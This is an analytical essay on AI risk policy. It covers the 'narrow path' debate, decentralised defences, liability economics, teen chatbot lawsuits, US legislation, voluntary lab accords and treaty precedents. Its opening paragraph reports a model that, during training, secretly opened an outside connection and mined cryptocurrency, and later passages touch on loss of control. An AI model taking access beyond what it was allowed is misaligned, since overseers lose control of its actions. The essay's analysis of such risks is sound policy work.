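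Both could be right about the models they had seen. Hammond was talking about how well a model usually follows instructions, and Raskin about what happens when it fails to follow them. A model can get better at following instructions while its rare failures become more dangerous. In 2026 Raskin described a model that, while Alibaba was still training it, opened a hidden connection to the outside and began mining cryptocurrency. The company's security staff noticed what looked like a hacker and traced it to the AI. Raskin says they discovered it only by accident. The case should make us less confident that basic access limits will be enough for much more capable systems.

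### How narrow the path is

A made-up example shows why small groups of bad actors matter so much to Harris's case. Suppose 100 million people can use a model that helps to build a weapon, one in ten million of them tries to build it each year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The risk of a disaster is then about 1% a year, or about 40% over 50 years. Taking the model away from 90 million people cuts the annual risk by 90%. Harris leaves out that making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed cuts the risk by the same amount and lets everyone keep access.

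In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, builds a programme on that second option. He wants to speed up technology that helps people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. Three months before the TED talk, he had described much the same two failures as Harris. He argues that where attacking is easier than defending, openness leads to a catastrophe or to a "protector" who takes power and keeps it. But he adds that central control can cause catastrophes too. He notes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air.

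Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters slow the virus, pocket testers detect it, and 60% of people wear masks when the tester beeps and stay at home when infected. If those people infected nobody, the outbreak would end as long as each case would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others. If each case normally infected six others, the filters would first have to prevent nearly 60% of infections. Both measures work whether the virus came from a bat, a terrorist or a state, and neither has to be perfect.

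Buterin accepts that the best objection is that defences like these could take decades, while AGI may be only a few years away. Besides legal liability, he suggests a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a permission every week. This is surprisingly centralised for someone arguing for decentralisation, but the bodies' power would be limited. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so they could stop everyone but couldn't stop one country and spare another.

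He has also argued that a hostile superintelligence might fail to kill everyone if people had good enough defences against engineered diseases, hacking and persuasion. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the AI researcher Abram Demski objects that such a system would probably find a better method than any people had thought of. This is a serious problem for a list of defences, but much less of one when the attacker is a person using the AI of 2026.

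Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar position from a less dramatic view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, should be the main answer to catastrophic risks. Their 2026 essay contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that governments can track. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so restrictions may cause only a few months' delay. For a longer delay, a government would have to license models, then restrict downloads, and perhaps eventually control where researchers may travel.

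They prefer to protect the places where attackers do damage. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, for example, and security experts can test hospitals and power grids. Their precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed humans for years and anyone can download it, but defenders have gained more from it than attackers because they know their own systems better. This precedent is less reassuring for biology, because finding a software flaw helps defenders fix it, while designing a virus doesn't provide a vaccine against it.

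Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs a government that can fund and coordinate work across many agencies, and that the United States is bad at this. They also accept that restricting access can help for a short time. They therefore disagree with the hosts less than it first appears, especially as Raskin wants an "Apollo mission" to strengthen society's defences. The sharper disagreement is about control. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Kapoor and Narayanan's policies may be right, but calls it "deeply wrong" to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

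Better defences would widen the path, but for some technologies there may be no path. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb by microwaving sand. Perhaps only near-total surveillance could save such a world. In an interview transcribed in StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), Harris discusses this argument and grants that some people will call the narrow path impossible. He answers that people can find it only if they commit to looking, which is a reason to look but not evidence that the path exists.

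### What would count as responsibility

Harris uses "responsibility" in two ways. In the TED talk he pairs it with wisdom, foresight and discernment, which nobody can measure and every AI company will claim to have. In the 2026 interview he asks for oversight and democratic accountability wherever power becomes concentrated. These are much easier to check, because one can ask who would notice an abuse and whether they could stop it in time.

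For a police force with X-ray glasses, a check might be a judge who can refuse a search and a record that officers can't delete. For a company, it would be outsiders who can block a release. Anthropic may have chosen the right 40 companies for Mythos, but it made the choice itself, and according to Raskin, other countries' governments couldn't even examine the model. The hardest case is the 16-year-old with a downloaded model, because the developer can't take it back. Any check has to come before the developer publishes the model or when the teenager tries to order DNA.

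Even this leaves open how much oversight is enough. Governments match power with responsibility on the roads, where a lorry driver needs a harder test than a car driver, and they can use accident figures to check whether the rules are working. There are no such figures for a catastrophe that has never happened. A supporter of open models can argue that users who face prosecution are responsible enough, a supporter of licensing can disagree, and both can sincerely claim to be on the narrow path. Harris's phrase helps identify extreme cases, such as a secret surveillance system that no court can inspect, but it can't settle whether a company should publish its next model.

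## The remedies and whether they would change the incentives

In the TED talk, Harris sorts his policies by the outcome each should prevent. He proposes product liability for AI developers and limits on manipulative AI companions for children to prevent chaos. To prevent dystopia, he proposes legally protecting employees who report dangers inside AI companies and campaigning globally against pervasive surveillance.

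In April 2026, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) published a longer list, *The AI Roadmap*, which sets out seven principles. Companies should build AI safely and transparently, owe the public a duty of care, design for human well-being, avoid automating away meaningful work, and respect rights and freedom. Countries should agree on limits, and society should balance the power that AI confers. CHT wants to carry out each principle through norms, laws and product design together.

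In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Camille Carlton and Pete Furlong of its policy team explain how this would work. For accountability, the norm is that AI is a product and its maker is responsible for it. A law would make that norm enforceable, and companies would design safer products to avoid being sued, much as carmakers fit airbags.

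The Roadmap's most direct answer to the race is independent safety testing before release. If the law makes every lab in the country run the same tests, none falls behind the others by being careful. Foreign labs could still gain an advantage, at least outside that country's market. Testing before release would also miss any model that a lab keeps for its own research, and this gap matters more as AI speeds up AI development.

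### Liability and the size of the prize

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective or unreasonably dangerous product. Furlong likes it because it needs few detailed rules. The company works out how to make its product safe, knowing that it will have to pay for the harm if it doesn't.

Suppose skipping some safety tests saves a lab $10 million but carries a 10% chance of causing $200 million in harm. If the victims bear the harm, the lab gains by skipping the tests. But if the lab has to pay for all of the harm, skipping them costs it $20 million on average, so it runs the tests.

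If skipping the tests also adds one percentage point to the lab's chance of winning a $100 billion prize, that extra chance is worth $1 billion, and the lab comes out $990 million ahead even after paying for the harm. A court would have to award about fifty times the harm to make skipping the tests unprofitable, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. A $100 billion prize is not especially large. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic had described a path to more than $2 trillion.

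Harris says in the talk that lawsuits and other risks are "nothing compared to the prize" of reaching AGI first. He is explaining why companies cut corners, but if he is right, ordinary product liability, one of the remedies he proposes, will do little to slow the leading labs.

Much of the $1 billion that a lab gains from the shortcut comes from reducing a rival's chance of winning. An economist who compares that gain with the $20 million in expected harm might therefore wrongly conclude that the shortcut should go ahead. If two labs both take it, neither gains on the other, and each ends up $10 million worse off than if both had run the tests. But a lab that runs the tests alone loses $1 billion in expected value, so both skip them, and the prisoner's dilemma remains even though the courts are working perfectly.

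Very large disasters are even harder to deter through liability. A company worth $1.4 trillion cannot pay for $14 trillion of damage, so it has a financial reason to consider at most a tenth of that risk. If people lost control of AI altogether, there might be no courts left to hold the company liable.

Liability also depends on someone tracing the harm to its cause. In the example without a prize, if victims can prove their case only half the time, the lab expects to pay $10 million, which is what the shortcut saves. This is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, who may know that a company skipped a test or ignored the result. It also supports Harris's suggestion that AI agents should carry something like a driving licence, so that the police or a victim can find out who launched them.

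### The chatbot lawsuits

Liability should work better where a shortcut brings little advantage in the race to AGI. Making a chatbot less likely to form an intimate bond with a 14-year-old may cost some revenue, but it probably won't decide who builds AGI. Carlton would partly disagree, because companies use intimate conversations to improve their models. But a leading lab has many other sources of data, and children's conversations seem unlikely to be important.

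CHT worked on two of the best-known cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed product liability claims to go forward. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

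The other case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. In its formal response that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. CHT's norm that responsibility lies with the company, not only the user, is meant to counter this kind of defence.

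Both companies changed their products for teenagers before any jury had ruled against them. They also faced bad publicity and pressure from politicians, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause. But liability should produce changes like these, and neither company's changes put it at much of a disadvantage in building more capable AI. The Character.AI settlement has a drawback for everyone else, because it left the question of protected speech without a ruling from a higher court.

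Carlton thinks that giving a chatbot's output free-speech protection would be the first step towards legal personhood, which would leave victims suing a chatbot with no money. The speech defence is a real threat to these lawsuits, but it doesn't depend on personhood, since books have free-speech protection without being persons. Personhood would not automatically excuse the company either, because employers often have to pay for harm done by their employees. A law that makes companies responsible for the AI they deploy would address the problem more directly than a ban on personhood, although a state could pass both.

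### Congress and the states

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or a failure to warn. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley had introduced that May, would forbid companies to punish employees who report AI dangers. The bill covers serious dangers to the public as well as broken laws, which matters because much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

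Both were still bills when the Center for Humane Technology discussed them in April 2026. Each has support from both parties, but neither has moved quickly. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

States have gone further. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects some whistleblowers. A similar law in New York is due to take effect in January 2027. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of what the shortcut was worth in the example above. Such laws are useful mostly because they bring out information that regulators, journalists and people harmed by AI can use.

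California law also requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. This is close to what Harris asked for at TED.

Technology companies have tried to get the federal government to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Trump told officials to leave child safety out of the federal override they were to draft for Congress. Rules on children's chatbots therefore have the best political protection, but they have the least effect on the race between the leading labs.

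Supporters of an override argue that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Carlton asks how a companion chatbot is supposed to help the United States compete with China, which is a good answer for most of the state bills she describes. It works less well for rules on frontier models, where delay could affect the American lead. Hammond objects to the moratorium for a different reason. He said on the podcast that existing rules in healthcare, finance and education slowed the spread of AI much more than AI-specific laws did.

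### What companies and governments have promised

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

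In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A shared deadline is useful because no company has to bear the cost of an audit while its rivals avoid it. But the accord is not legally binding, and *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight goes. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks selling risky securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

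A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. If a company tells the public that independent auditors check its models and the claim is misleading, a state could sue under consumer protection law, the kind of law New Mexico used to sue Meta. Such a suit would punish a company for misdescribing its audits, but not for commissioning weak ones and describing them accurately.

OpenAI's November proposal comes closer than the accord to limiting AI capability, which is what labs compete over. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their systems. The proposal currently binds no developer, including OpenAI. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, welcomes the idea but argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

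It also needs a measure of capability that rivals will accept. Fauchet asks how anyone would measure, test and enforce the limits, and expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two. Each lab would have a reason to improve its models in ways that the agreed measure missed. If the limit applied to scores on general science exams, for example, a lab could stay under it and still build a model that is much better at hacking.

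### Harris's precedents

Harris has gone further than the accord or OpenAI's proposal. He wants enforceable international limits on dangerous AI, with monitoring of computing power, according to StationLM's summary of his April 2026 interview. CHT has also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration, as it appears on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

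To show that such restraint is possible, Harris named three precedents at TED. He conceded that AI is much harder than any of them.

| Case | Who had to hold back | How others could detect cheating | What holding back cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | A few nuclear states | Fallout and seismic waves | Little at first, because underground tests were still allowed |
| Montreal Protocol | A few dozen chemical producers and the countries that regulated them | Samples of the atmosphere | Modest, because substitutes were available |
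| Human germline editing | Any capable laboratory or fertility clinic | Poorly, unless someone talked | Little, with no quick commercial or military reward |
| Limits on frontier AI | A few leading companies now, perhaps many later | Large data centres are visible, but new methods are not | Possibly trillions of dollars and a military lead |

The nuclear case is politically the closest, because rivals who deeply distrusted each other reached an agreement. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and the two superpowers then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty. The world's stockpile of warheads roughly doubled by 1986. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. A treaty banning all tests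 followed in 1996. It has a monitoring network of more than 300 stations but has never come into force. The major powers had nevertheless stopped testing by 1996, which is better evidence for Harris than the treaty he mentions.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a much greater success, but its incentives were unusually good. The US government estimated that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if it acted alone, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. To draw in more reluctant countries, the treaty restricted trade with nonmembers and later paid poorer members to comply. AI negotiators could copy these measures, for example by giving only members access to advanced chips.

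Harris says that the United States and China coordinated to prevent germline editing, which changes DNA that children inherit. Scientists from both countries did discuss it together, but the governments acted separately. Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for it since 2015. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019, after he announced the birth of gene-edited twins, and later made the practice a crime. The world found out about the twins because people talked and He Jiankui wanted recognition, whereas a lab with a secret AI advantage might have good reason to keep quiet.

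AI differs most from all three in the cost of restraint. Martin cites a projection that AI investment will account for as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. Slowing that investment could hurt investors and workers well outside the AI industry, who would then have reason to oppose an agreement even if the labs wanted one.

Verification may be easier than critics assume, at least at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computation used to train a model and track AI chips to check compliance. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after two years a lab could stay under the cap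 and build a model that would once have needed nine times the cap.

The proposal therefore also restricts dangerous research, which is much harder to police. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that harmless AI work is difficult to tell from dangerous work. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but a better training method may fit in a few pages of code. A treaty could probably delay dangerous AI development, but it would become harder to enforce with each improvement in methods.

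### Hammond's alternative and public defences

Hammond wants stricter oversight of the leading labs, including AI-specific safety standards for the development of powerful AGI. In most other sectors he wants a regulatory "jubilee" that would leave far fewer rules, because he thinks many existing ones no longer fit their purpose. He has also called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, but he opposes a secret government lab to build AGI, which he thinks would be dangerous and slower than leaving the work to companies.

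Hammond's first priority is for the United States and its allies to keep their lead over China, by controlling exports of the best chips and making it easier to build data centres and power plants. This may speed up the race if China responds by trying harder, but a lead also gives American labs time to be cautious. If they are a year ahead, they can spend three months on safety tests and still be nine months ahead. Because the labs compete with each other, they won't do this on their own, so Hammond's plan depends on the oversight being strict enough to make them.

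He is also more hopeful about international agreement than his emphasis on the lead might suggest. He argues that so few organisations can build the most powerful systems that they should be able to coordinate, as countries have over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The jubilee is the weakest part of his plan. Overseeing a lab won't stop a hospital from using a sound model badly, and medical rules are one way to catch that. Some of those rules are surely out of date, but it would be safer to replace them one at a time.

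Raskin's "Apollo mission" for society's defences would need the least cooperation, because a government can fund it without waiting for China or any AI company to agree. He argues that venture capitalists will not pay for these defences until it is too late, and points to cybersecurity, where companies put their infrastructure online without much incentive to protect it. A secure power grid or an early warning of a new virus also benefits people who never paid for it, so private investors will usually spend too little on such defences.

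The money needed could be small by the industry's standards. StationLM's summary cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that spending on making AI more powerful exceeds spending on making it safe by 2,000 to 1. If that is roughly right, moving 1% of the larger sum to safety would multiply safety spending by about 21. Better defences would reduce the damage from people misusing AI even if the labs never agree to slow down, but the extra spending would not remove a lab's reason to race.
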